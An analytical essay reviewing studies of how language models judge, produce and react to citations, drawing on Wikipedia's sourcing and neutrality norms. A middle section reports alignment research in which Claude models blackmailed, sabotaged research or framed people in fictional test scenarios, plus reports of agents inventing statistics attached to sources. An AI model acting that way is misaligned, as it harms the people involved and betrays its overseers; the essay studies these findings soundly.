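In Ando and Harada's results, leaving out Llama 1B, models that chose "citation needed" sentences more often also tended to agree with people more often, with a correlation of about 0.73. This is evidence against their conclusion that the models' preference for these sentences reduces agreement with people. DeepSeek had the second-largest excess and the highest agreement, while Command R+ had the smallest excess and nearly the lowest agreement.

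The most likely reason is that more capable models both choose tagged sentences more often and agree with people more often. A given model might still agree with people more if it chose tagged sentences less. But if the preference for tagged sentences were mainly a mistake learned from Wikipedia, it would be odd that the models with the strongest preference were generally better at predicting what people wanted.

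Noise in the human answers could explain the pattern. Suppose the tagged sentence needs a source more than the other sentence in 75% of pairs. A careful judge would choose it 75% of the time. An annotator who judged a third of the pairs carefully and in effect guessed on the rest would choose it (1/3 × 75%) + (2/3 × 50%), or about 58% of the time. These rates almost exactly match those of Llama 70B and people, respectively, even though the judge and the annotator in this example apply the same standard.

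"Guessing" here could include personal taste as well as carelessness. An annotator with unusual but stable opinions would pass the repeated-pair check, and someone answering at random would still match on both repeats a quarter of the time.

Noise can't explain all the differences between models and people. It pulls choices towards 50%, so if people were just noisier than models, models would also have chosen sentences with numbers more often than people did. Models chose them less often, and most models chose sentences with names less than half the time. Models and people probably weigh some kinds of sentence differently, but the size of the gap for tagged sentences doesn't reliably measure how differently.

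### Did the models see the tags?

If the words "citation needed" were still in the sentences, a model could have picked out those sentences from the tag alone. Ando and Harada don't print their prompt or say whether they removed the tags. In *WikiSQE*, Ando, Sekine and Komachi (2023) describe the dataset that the sentences come from. They removed all tags for their own experiments but also published a version that keeps them.

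The "citation needed" tags were probably hidden. If a capable model had seen the tag at the end of one sentence, it would surely have chosen that sentence much more than 75% of the time when asked which one should get a citation, and people would presumably have chosen it more than 59% of the time.

The dataset covers English Wikipedia's edit history up to March 2019, years before any of these models were trained, so their training data may have included some of the sentences with their tags. Although the experiment hid the tags, it can't rule out that a model chose some sentences because it had memorised their tags.

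Ando and Harada argue that because the tag is common on Wikipedia, it is likely to be common in training data too. It accounts for 69% of the labels in the dataset, so it is common compared with other tags. But Ando and colleagues estimate that it appears on only one in 5,000 sentences. Cleaning also removes some or all of the tags from many training datasets.

The researchers also suggest that some correction in training may explain why Mistral Large and Command R+ had rates close to people's, but they have no direct evidence for this. A simpler possibility is that these models were worse at telling which sentences needed a source. The versions tested date from February and August 2024. Together with Mistral Small, also from February 2024, they were the oldest models in the study, and these three had the smallest excesses of the ten models that did better than guessing.

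### How many of the tagged sentences were medical?

"Medical citation needed" is the only tag in the paper's medical group, and the only one in its list of groups that is about missing citations. Ando and Harada count it as a kind of "citation needed" tag, so the models' preference for tagged sentences may be mostly a preference for medical ones.

But the tagged set can't consist only of the medical group, because people chose medical sentences about 63% of the time on average and tagged sentences 58.7% of the time. Some sentences in the other groups may have had an ordinary "citation needed" tag as well as the tag that put them in their group, since the same sentence can appear under several labels in the dataset. The paper also mentions 19 selected tags but lists only 17, so the ordinary tag could be one of the two missing.

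The paper doesn't report how many of the tagged sentences were medical. If people chose the non-medical ones half the time, about two thirds of the set must have been medical to produce an average of 58.7%. The true share could be quite different, because the 50% is an assumption.

A high share would weaken the argument about training data a good deal. Models can learn from textbooks, news articles, health websites or their developers' safety training that medical claims need evidence, without seeing a Wikipedia tag. They also agreed with people somewhat more on medical sentences than on others (DeepSeek 67.1%, against 62.7% overall). To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to report, from the data they already have, how often models chose tagged medical sentences and how often they chose tagged non-medical ones.

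### Whose preferences?

The study treats the annotators' choices as the standard. Nothing in the paper suggests that the annotators were Wikipedia editors, and the researchers describe the goal as matching users' preferences. But editors added the tags, and the models may be closer to the editors' standard than the annotators are.

How often people prefer tagged sentences also depends on the comparison and the instructions. For *WikiSQE*, Ando and colleagues gave online workers a definition of the "citation needed" tag and some examples, then asked which of two sentences it suited better. The workers chose the sentence that had the tag 75.5% of the time. GPT-4, which received a short description and four examples, did so 67% of the time. People therefore chose tagged sentences more often than the model did, the opposite of the later result.

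The workers saw only ten pairs for this tag, so the difference could be due to chance. Their task was also easier in one respect, because the other sentence never had a tag of any kind. Still, they chose tagged sentences about as often as Llama 70B did in the later study. Ando and Harada's annotators might have matched that rate if they had been given clearer instructions or less confusing alternatives.

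Nobody knows how often two people would agree on the later study's pairs, because only one person judged each pair. In the example above, where an annotator guesses on two thirds of the pairs, a model with perfect judgement would agree with that annotator 67% of the time, and two such annotators would agree with each other 56% of the time. DeepSeek's 62.7% would then be close to the maximum and better than a second person would do. If people would agree 85% of the time, the same score would be poor. Ando and Harada call the models' ability insufficient, but to support that they would need at least a second person's judgement on a sample of the pairs.

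People's preferences about citations also vary with the setting. In *Search Arena* (2025), users comparing answers from models that search the web preferred those with more citations, even when the citations were irrelevant to the claims. In *SciArena* (2025), people comparing answers about scientific literature were less likely to prefer an answer with irrelevant citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analysed preferences from the same platform and found that people liked more varied citations but fewer of them overall. These studies concern whole answers rather than single sentences, but they give a reason not to substitute users' preferences for the citation norm.

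### Training models on people's choices

Ando and Harada also tried to teach five of the models people's preferences. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. They trained on 1,206 pairs and tested on 1,288 others.

Agreement with people rose by an average of 5.76%, again in relative terms, or only about 3 percentage points from the models' original scores. It rose by 11.8% for Llama 1B, 9.7% for Mistral Large and 9.1% for Llama 3B, but fell by 0.2% for Mistral Small and 1.6% for Llama 70B. Both falls are small enough to be chance, so the training seems not to have helped these two models.

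Llama 1B's gain takes it from 50% to about 56%. The rule based only on groups would score roughly the same, so the model may have learned little more than to prefer medical sentences. Mistral Large's gain is more interesting because it implies a score of about 65%, higher than that of any untrained model in the study.

The researchers conclude that the training reduced the influence of Wikipedia and other training data. They don't report whether the trained models chose "citation needed" sentences less often, which would be the natural check. The agreement they report for each group gives the conclusion little support. If the training had worked by correcting an excessive preference for tagged sentences, we would expect large gains on medical sentences, which all had such a tag. But on those sentences, Llama 3B's agreement rose by only 1.7%, and agreement fell by 5.3% for Llama 70B, which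 had the most excessive preference. Llama 1B's agreement rose by 15.9%, but it had no excessive preference to correct.

With only about 320 test pairs per group, these figures are also too uncertain to show that the training failed. If the models' original preference came from learning editors' standards, training them to match lay readers could raise their scores while making them worse at applying Wikipedia's norm.

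### Asking about one sentence at a time

A model that ranks sentences well may still mark far too many as needing a source, because a forced choice doesn't show where its threshold lies. Baigutanova and colleagues tested this more directly by asking models whether a sentence needed a reference, yes or no. The models received the same input as the trained Wikimedia tool, including the neighbouring sentences. The researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to "yes" and "no" and scored the results against the footnotes in featured articles.

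Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, flagged 79% of the footnoted sentences as needing a source. But only 54% of the sentences it flagged had a footnote, barely more than the 50% that random flagging would give on this test. These figures imply that it also flagged about 67% of the sentences without a footnote. Its overall accuracy was 56%, against 69% for the much smaller model trained on footnotes.

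Mistral 7B flagged even more of the sentences without a footnote, about 84%, but Llama 3.1 8B flagged only 43%. The 8B model's accuracy was about the same as the 70B model's because it also missed many more of the footnoted sentences. The 8B and 70B models differed much more in how often they answered "yes" than in how well they distinguished the two kinds of sentence.

A model might mark too many sentences as needing a source because it has learned a vague idea that factual statements need citations. It might also do so if it has learned the norm but isn't shown the footnotes, because the test counts a sentence as not needing a source even if a footnote later in the paragraph covers it. In Redi and colleagues' test, editors also asked for more sources than the articles contained, and they scored below a model trained on footnotes.

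All of these models are old. The newest versions in Ando and Harada's study date from September 2025, and Baigutanova and colleagues chose models that the Wikimedia Foundation might realistically be able to run, rather than the strongest available. Quaremba and colleagues tested a somewhat newer model, GPT-5.2, on English claims from featured articles. It was right 75% of the time when given a short instruction and no examples.

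The reported accuracy and F1 imply that GPT-5.2 flagged about 98% of the claims labelled as needing a source and 48% of the others. It separated the two groups much better than Llama 3 70B did, but part of the difference must come from the test, which took its negative examples only from paragraphs with no footnotes. A footnote elsewhere in the paragraph therefore can't explain why GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the negative examples. Either it flagged claims that don't need a source under the norm, or many of those paragraphs should have had a footnote.

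## Does explaining the rule to a model help?

GPT-5.2 got its 75% in English without being told Wikipedia's rule. The short instruction asked whether a claim "requires a citation" and didn't mention Wikipedia, so the model had to use its own idea of what needs a source. If a model can use a norm, stating the norm should change its answers where they were wrong. GPT-5.2 was already flagging nearly all the claims that Wikipedia says need a citation, so the changes should mostly be to claims that Wikipedia exempts.

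Quaremba and colleagues also wrote a longer prompt, in which they named Wikipedia, asked the model to think step by step, and listed 11 of Redi and colleagues' 13 reasons for and against citing, each with a one-line definition. They left out the exemptions for opening sections and for claims with a citation elsewhere in the article. The longer prompt raised GPT-5.2's accuracy in English to 80.6%, but hardly changed its average over eight languages with plenty of digital text. For a third version, they added four labelled examples to the short prompt.

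| Language | Short prompt | Fuller prompt | Short prompt with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.0% | 80.6% | 82.0% |
| Portuguese | 58.8% | 57.0% | 58.8% |
| German | 54.4% | 51.6% | 54.0% |
| Russian | 65.2% | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Italian | 60.5% | 55.2% | 68.6% |
| Vietnamese | 64.4% | 66.4% | 69.0% |
| Turkish | 69.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Dutch | 50.6% | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| Average | 62.3% | 61.6% | 65.7% |

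### Which answers changed

The accuracy and F1 scores imply that the English gain came entirely from claims without footnotes. With either prompt, GPT-5.2 flagged about 243 of the 250 claims labelled as needing a source. Of the 250 claims without footnotes, it flagged 119 with the short prompt and 90 with the fuller one. In German, the fuller prompt raised these false alarms from 221 to 233, and in Italian from about 188 to 218.

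A model that used the rule could produce the English result, because the fuller prompt exempts plot summaries and at least some of the English claims without footnotes come from plot summaries. The German result may also be consistent with using the rule. German editors often list sources at the end of an article instead of in footnotes, while the prompt says that general or historical claims need a source unless they are common knowledge. That covers almost any fact about a German river or town. A model that applied the prompt's list would flag such facts, and its answers would count as mistakes under the labels.

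But a model could also get these results by sorting sentences into types. Once a prompt links "plot" with "no citation needed", a model that recognises plot summaries by their style can stop flagging them without having learned why editors exempt them.

There is also little evidence that local footnote habits are the main problem. If they were, the fuller prompt should help in languages where editors rarely leave a paragraph without footnotes, such as Portuguese and Russian, but GPT-5.2's accuracy fell slightly in both. Across all 18 languages, the correlation between the share of claims from paragraphs without footnotes and the change in accuracy is only about −0.24, and it almost disappears without English. Differences of two or three points on 500 claims could be chance, so these results don't rule out the explanation.

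Of all 18 languages, Italian had the largest fall for both models that Quaremba and colleagues prompted, 5.3 points for GPT-5.2 and 11.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is the oddest result because Redi and colleagues based their list partly on Italian Wikipedia's own rules, so the list should suit Italian articles fairly well.

### Examples helped more than the explanation

For each of the two models, the fuller prompt raised accuracy in 8 of the 18 languages, while adding four examples to the short prompt raised it in 15. GPT-5.2 averaged 58.5% across all the languages when given both the explanation and the examples, and 61.6% when given the examples alone.

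Four examples can't convey much of a rule. They may only have shown that "no" was a common answer. In Uzbek, where the gain was largest, GPT-5.2's false alarms fell from 206 to 146, and it missed about eight more of the claims labelled as needing a source. This could happen if the model had learned the norm but had been flagging too many claims, or if it had not learned the norm and just became less likely to answer "yes".

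The fuller prompt was also a poor test of whether reasons help, because most of the reasons it lists are only kinds of content. It changed several things at once, so the gain in English could have come from the list, the mention of Wikipedia or the request to think step by step.

### When more guidance lowers the score

*Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Majer and Šnajder, 2024) varied the amount of explanation more systematically. It used five datasets in which people had picked out factual claims or claims worth fact-checking, and turned those people's guidelines into prompts. The simplest prompt was just a yes-or-no question. The second defined the task and gave the possible labels, the third added explanations of the labels or general principles, and the fullest also included examples from the guidelines. The table shows the F1 scores of GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations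 old.

| Dataset | Bare question | Definition | With explanation | With examples too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential debates (worth checking) | 0.805 | 0.885 | 0.889 | 0.927 |
| COVID-19 tweets (worth checking) | 0.467 | 0.552 | 0.583 | 0.556 |
| Environmental reports (worth checking) | 0.416 | 0.773 | 0.690 | 0.596 |
| COVID-19 news (worth checking) | 0.583 | 0.572 | 0.480 | 0.523 |
| Governors' speeches (factual) | 0.844 | 0.679 | 0.541 | 0.563 |

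A short definition of the task produced the largest gain, nearly doubling GPT-4's score on the environmental dataset. That dataset focuses on greenwashing, so "check-worthy" has a narrower meaning there than the phrase suggests, and GPT-4 was unlikely to infer that meaning from the question alone. Adding further explanation and examples erased about half of the gain.

On the governors' speeches, every fuller prompt did worse than the bare question. All three models consistently missed the factual claim in the same 65 sentences, such as "Too many people are struggling to make ends meet." Majer and Šnajder suggest that the guidelines are too restrictive, or that the models interpreted them that way. Missing context was also part of the problem, since adding the sentences before and after each claim raised GPT-4's score with the fullest prompt from 0.563 to 0.727. This was still below its score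 with the bare question.

Unreliable labels are a weak explanation for this fall, because labellers agreed with each other more on the speeches than on the environmental reports or the news. But the form of the question may have contributed. The fuller prompts allowed the answer "maybe", followed by a second question, while the bare question allowed only "yes" or "no".

Majer and Šnajder raise the possibility that the GPT models had seen the presidential debates dataset in training, as it had been public for years. That would weaken what looks like the best evidence that a model can use written guidelines, the steady improvement on this dataset. Llama 3 8B did about as well as the GPT models on the other datasets but worse on this one, where its score fell from 0.743 with the bare question to 0.637 with the fullest prompt.

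A model that understands a set of guidelines should rarely do worse when given more of them. If it does, either it misread the guidelines or the people who made the labels didn't follow the guidelines they wrote. Citation labels have the second problem too, because editors also add footnotes out of habit or to protect their text.

### Wikipedia's neutrality policy

Wikipedia also has a detailed neutrality policy, which requires articles to describe disputes without taking sides. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan et al., 2026) tested how well GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium could apply it. These models date from early 2024 or before, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

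The test used Wikipedia edits from 2004 to 2019 in which an editor had rewritten a passage to make it neutral. The models received either the original or the rewrite and had to classify it as biased or neutral. Some prompts contained only this task, while others also included the main points of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, such as "Avoid stating opinions as facts".

The policy text made almost no difference. GPT-4 was right 59% of the time without it and 63% with it, a gap small enough to be chance. Guessing would give 50%. With a more elaborate prompt that included 20 worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy reached 64%. GPT-3.5 called too many passages biased and Mistral Medium too few, and the policy text didn't correct either tendency.

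Nobody knows how high a perfect judge would have scored. Each label records one editor's decision about a passage, and the models didn't see the rest of the article. One sentence labeled as biased described people who can see far across the plains of Illinois and Lake Michigan on a clear day. It's hard to tell what the editor objected to, so a model could apply the policy well and still be marked wrong on this sentence.

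Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the models relied too heavily on loaded words, even when the passage attributed those words to someone else. GPT-4 flagged one passage for stating an opinion as fact, although it only reported that an advertisement had called Obama a hypocrite. Mistral Medium made the same mistake with a sentence reporting that Iran's rulers had denounced neckties as "a decadent symbol of western oppression".

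In the first case, GPT-4 repeated the policy almost word for word and then misapplied it because of a single word. A model told that controversial claims need a source could make a similar mistake by looking for words that sound controversial, and miss "The mayor knew the bridge was unsafe before it opened".

### Fixing bias was easier than finding it

GPT-4 did better when it was told that a passage was biased and only had to rewrite it. On average, it removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but these made up only 37% of the words it removed. Excluding very common words, the editors removed 2.4 words per passage and added 1.4, while GPT-4 removed 5.8 and added 8.0.

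告Asking GPT-4 to change as few words as possible helped only partly. In the simpler of two set-ups, the share of its removals that matched the editors' rose from 37% to 47%, but it removed 67% of the words the editors had removed, down from 77%.

Some rewrites removed the loaded word but kept the bias. An editor had deleted "noted" from a description of the photographer Mathew Brady. In one of its versions, GPT-4 replaced the word with "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is no more neutral. In other cases, GPT-4 arguably did better than the editor. In a description of a clinic offering herbal medicine, an editor changed "can treat" to "treats", which makes the claim stronger, while GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat".

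Paid online workers judged GPT-4's version more neutral than the editor's in about 70% of comparisons. They also tended to find it more fluent, which may have influenced how neutral they thought it was. The workers were more like ordinary readers than Wikipedia editors, so their preference doesn't show that GPT-4 applied the policy as editors would.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

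A prompt can draw only on what a model has already learned, but further training can change the model. Ando and Harada trained models on people's citation choices, but their data recorded only which sentence people chose, not why. Broader research on model behavior suggests that including the reasons might make a difference.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train older versions of its Claude models not to misbehave in fictional scenarios. In these scenarios, the model has a strong goal and a chance to achieve it by unethical means, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases before the extra training.

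The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI model behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses to such scenarios, adding instructions that led the model to discuss its values and obligations. They removed these instructions before training. The model behaved well in both sets, but training on the second reduced the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

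Another dataset did as well with about 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million in the largest set of scenarios like the test. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI model gives advice, which is quite different from the test, where the model itself has to act. The resulting model also did better on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct. Training on scenarios like the test had improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

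Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. The evidence points that way, but the instructions behind the best version of the scenarios also encouraged openness, respect for rules and leaving final decisions to humans, so the responses being compared may have differed in more than their reasoning.

The advice dataset has a similar problem. In the last step, Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%, so discussing dilemmas was not enough by itself. But the revision could have improved the advice as well as the reasons given for it.

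The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to behave better, so they hadn't merely memorised the text. But they still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Similarly, a model trained on Wikipedia's policy pages might describe the citation norm well as something Wikipedia's editors believe, but not follow it in its own writing.

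### How far such training carries

Training on reasons doesn't seem to have solved the wider problem of poor generalisation. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Anthropic had used the methods Kutasov and colleagues describe on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

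Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Even if such a model explains well why a claim needs a source, the explanation may reveal little about how it reached its answer.

However, training aimed at a particular failure can carry over to new tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the researchers had held back, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on larger models. These results cover only the most successful methods, and the agents worked on several benchmarks at once, which may have discouraged narrow fixes.

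These three studies are about conduct in general, not sourcing, but they make it plausible that a model trained only on labelled sentences could do well on Wikipedia and badly elsewhere, as Redi and colleagues' network did on political debates. Explaining each label, for example by saying that readers have no other way to check what the mayor knew, might help the model recognise similar accusations in a speech or a news report.

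But Claude presumably already knew that blackmail was wrong, and the extra training may mostly have made it act on that knowledge. Parts of the citation norm are conventions that a model couldn't work out from general principles. For example, editors can leave a repeated fact uncited within a paragraph but not in a table. To learn such conventions, a model would probably need examples or an explicit statement of the rule, however well it understood why readers want sources.

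Progress would also be harder to measure than it is with blackmail, which counts as a failure regardless of local custom. On most citation tests, a model would lose points for asking for sources that editors had forgotten to add.

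## Do models respond to what a citation supports or to its presence?

A model that writes its own answer has to identify which sentences need a source and find sources that support them. Researchers usually score this with two measures, which Liu and colleagues introduced for AI search engines, according to *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026). Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the sentence they follow. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a source that have a supporting citation.

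Suppose an answer about the bridge has ten sentences, and eight of them need a source. Six of the eight have one citation each, and five of those citations support their sentences. Precision is 5/6, or 83%, and recall is 5/8, or 63%. If the model deletes the bad citation, precision rises to 100%. If it instead adds correct citations to the two sentences that don't need any, precision rises to 7/8, or 88%. Neither change affects recall, so a model can have high precision and still leave the sentence about the mayor without a source.

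### Working links and missing support

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. It checked whether each link opened, whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence citing it, and whether the page supported the facts in that sentence. The table shows five of the models.

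| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they were. If several sentences without citations came before one with a citation, the researchers' program checked all of them against that source, although the citation may have applied only to the last one. Wikipedia's editors also have trouble telling how much text a footnote covers. The program also counted uncertain cases as failures.

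The researchers then varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. With at most 2 uses, pages supported the facts about 80% of the time for both models. With up to 150, the figure fell to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17% for GPT-5.4, while links and relevance stayed above 92%. Both models could evidently match facts to sources when they had few pages. With many, they seem to have lost track of which page contained which fact, but they kept citing relevant ones. A writer who cared about support would check again or leave the claim out, but only after noticing the problem. The models may not have noticed it, so the result doesn't prove that they were indifferent to support.

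Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, do much better. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked 98,020 claims from overviews collected in March and April 2026 and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. About 4.1% of all the claims conflicted with the cited pages, and the text that the researchers could retrieve did not address the other 7.0%. More reputable sources were not noticeably more likely to support the claims. The questions came from lists of trending searches, which are presumably easier to answer than the research tasks that Onweller and colleagues used.

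Citation precision also depends on how strictly researchers define support. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on unsolved biomedical questions, three open models gave 4,649 citations to papers and trials that exist. Of these, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Precision is 37% if only full support counts and 84% if partial support does too. With a second model as judge, the share of wrong papers was 10.6%.

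The same model can also score very differently in different products. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepTRACE* that 79% of citations were accurate in GPT-5's deep research mode, but only 31% in its ordinary web search mode. The share of relevant statements that no listed source supported was 12.5% in deep research mode and 58.9% in web search mode. These figures come from August 2025, and the model that judged support agreed only moderately with human checkers. But if the way a model searches and writes can more than double its citation accuracy, a low score is weak evidence about whether the model understands what citations are for.

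### No source found, or no need seen

A claim can lack a supporting citation because the model found no source, or because it didn't identify the claim as needing one. Recall doesn't distinguish between these failures. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating them by tracing errors through three open research systems. In each system, several agents search the web and take notes, and a main agent, the orchestrator, puts the final report together. Recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

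For each faulty sentence, the researchers compared an agent's output with the material it had received. If that material didn't support the sentence, they called the error a hallucination. Otherwise, the agent had the information but had taken it from an uncited note, left out the citation, or given an incomplete one.

Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports and 95% in TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it. A model that had learned that numbers and citations go together would be expected to make this error. A weak model that had learned to cite sources as support could also make it by recalling the page incorrectly, and TrajectoryKit's orchestrator ran on a much smaller model than the other two did.

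Most of AI-Q's errors were in its citations, so the system usually had the information it needed. On a larger set of 50 questions, its precision was 87.6% and its recall 64.5%. The orchestrator may have identified that a claim needed a source and then lost the reference, so the citation errors don't show that it missed the need. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of the source document, which suggests that the system had identified the need for a citation.

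Hirsch and colleagues separately tested two changes to AI-Q. First, they instructed the orchestrator not to use uncited information, which should help if it was ignoring the need for sources. Second, they replaced the agents' notes with extracts from the original pages, which should help if the orchestrator was losing track of sources. Recall rose to 69.6% with the instruction and 69.7% with the extracts. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so either gain could be chance, and the nearly equal gains give no reason to think one problem mattered more than the other.

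Recall also depends on how a study identifies the sentences that need a source. This study used GPT-5 mini, so leaving out a needed source would not lower the research system's score if GPT-5 mini also failed to flag the claim.

### What editors find in machine-written drafts

Wikipedia's volunteers see the same failures in drafts written with chatbots. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* lists warning signs including dead links with no archived copy, invented identifiers for journal articles, and ISBNs that fail their built-in arithmetic check. Since February 2025, ChatGPT has also sometimes left placeholder codes where it tried to insert a link.

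A placeholder code is an especially clear case of a citation that supports nothing, although a software fault may have produced it after the model found a real source. An invalid ISBN is weaker evidence of machine writing, because Harder and colleagues found that people were making that mistake years before ChatGPT.

For *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 editors who had used language models in their editing. Several said the models invented facts or references. One complained that Perplexity, an AI search engine, sometimes gave no sources and sometimes cited websites that exist mainly to show advertisements. Yet a newcomer learned that articles need citations by asking a chatbot how to start one. Chatbots can apparently state the requirement and still produce text that doesn't meet it, though these reports come from different people using different tools.

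The experienced editors checked and heavily revised what the models wrote. Newcomers had more trouble because they often couldn't tell which parts to keep. One participant, who had edited for 20 years, expected a new user to "just accept, accept, accept" the suggestions. Other editors' reactions depended partly on whether they recognised the text as machine-written. One participant was praised for a revision ChatGPT had written, while another had seen people attack an article because it was AI-generated. The interviews record what editors remember, so they can't show how common bad references are.

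### English Wikipedia's rules on such text

In August 2025, English Wikipedia began allowing administrators to delete some machine-written pages without the usual discussion. One ground for deletion is an obviously false source, such as a book that doesn't exist or a link to something unrelated. heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* gives the guideline's example of a paper about a beetle species cited in a computer science article. The paper exists, so a check for working references would pass it.

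A Wikipedia guideline of 24 November 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), banned only generating new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026, editors accepted a much broader ban, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for improvements to their own writing, provided it adds no content, and may use one to translate articles from other Wikipedias under separate rules. Even for the first exception, the guideline warns that a model can change the meaning of a sentence so that its sources no longer support it, a change that would not show in the footnote. The ban was still in force in October, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

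The guideline also says that style alone is not enough evidence to punish an editor, and recommends checking whether the text follows the content policies. Wikipedia's field guide to signs of AI writing similarly describes the patterns it lists as potential signs of a problem, not the problem itself.

But checking every source takes far longer than generating the text. Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, editors may therefore remove a series of contributions without reviewing each one if the contributor has a history of AI use and certain other conditions hold. Anyone may restore the text, but must first review it closely and check that its sources support it.

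### When a citation accompanies a claim

Models also read citations, for example when they use web pages to answer a question or grade another model's answer. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims with a real citation, an invented one or none. Another model then judged whether each reply was wrong.

An invented citation beside a true claim raised the error rate in every model, by between 3 and 22 percentage points. Khurana and colleagues describe this as models denying correct facts under pressure from authority. But a model that deferred to a citation should become more willing to accept a true claim, not less. The results for false claims suggest a different explanation, at least for some models:

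| Model | Change in errors on true claims with an invented citation | Errors on false claims with an invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 points | Fell |
| GPT 5.4 mini | +19.6 points | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 points | Fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 points | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 points | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 points | Rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 points | Hardly changed |

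The three models whose errors on true claims increased most made fewer errors on false ones. The simplest explanation is that the citation made them more likely to reject any claim it accompanied. The Gemma models and Phi-4 accepted more false claims, which looks like deference to the citation, but they also rejected more true ones, which deference doesn't explain.

Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models. This result does not show whether the models responded to a citation's presence or its content, because "real" here means only that the publication exists. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, and those for general knowledge all came from other fields. The design did not ensure that a real publication supported the claim beside it, so some of the errors could be reasonable responses to a mismatch between the two.

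Some models responded to how well the source fitted the topic. When legal claims came with legal citations, DeepSeek V3.2 was wrong 7% of the time, compared with 36% when the citations came from other fields. The model was therefore reacting to more than the presence of a citation, though a source can be on topic without supporting the claim.

The prestige of the journal made no consistent difference. An invented article in *Nature* had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal. The models may not have responded to the quality of the source, which is essential under Wikipedia's norm, or they may have detected that all of these articles were invented and therefore equally worthless as sources.

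### Fake references and model judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, so a grader that rewards references just for being present could affect both test results and training. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tests for this by having a model invent a plausible book source with an author, year and page number.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a harsher test. A model rewrites wrong answers to include one or two fake citations and academic jargon, and rewrites correct answers to sound casual and hesitant. If a judge then prefers the wrong answer, the cause may be the citations, the jargon or the confident tone. The test can show whether presentation fools a judge, but it can't isolate the effect of the citations.

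*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) changed less and found no such bias in GPT-4o mini. It first added real references on the general subject to the end of each answer, then tried spreading references through the text to imitate a well-sourced essay. Neither change made the judge favor the answers. It often called the citations "unnecessary" and lowered the score because of them. The judge may have been applying the norm, since references that support nothing in particular are unnecessary, or it may just have penalized an unusual format.

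The judge's own comments may not show whether it responded to what the citation supports or to its presence. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models a controversial question and two paragraphs, one supporting "yes" and the other "no". It counted how often the model's answer agreed with each paragraph, showing the paragraphs in both orders because order affects the result. It also asked the models directly whether they found a paragraph convincing. The two measures had little relation. A model might therefore dismiss a reference when asked about it and still be swayed by it, or call it convincing without being swayed.

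### How votes for citations reward the marker

The votes in *Search Arena* show how training could teach models to add citations that support nothing. Users compared two answers and chose the one they preferred, casting about 12,000 votes in all. The researchers modelled the probability that answer A beats answer B as

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B + *βd*)),

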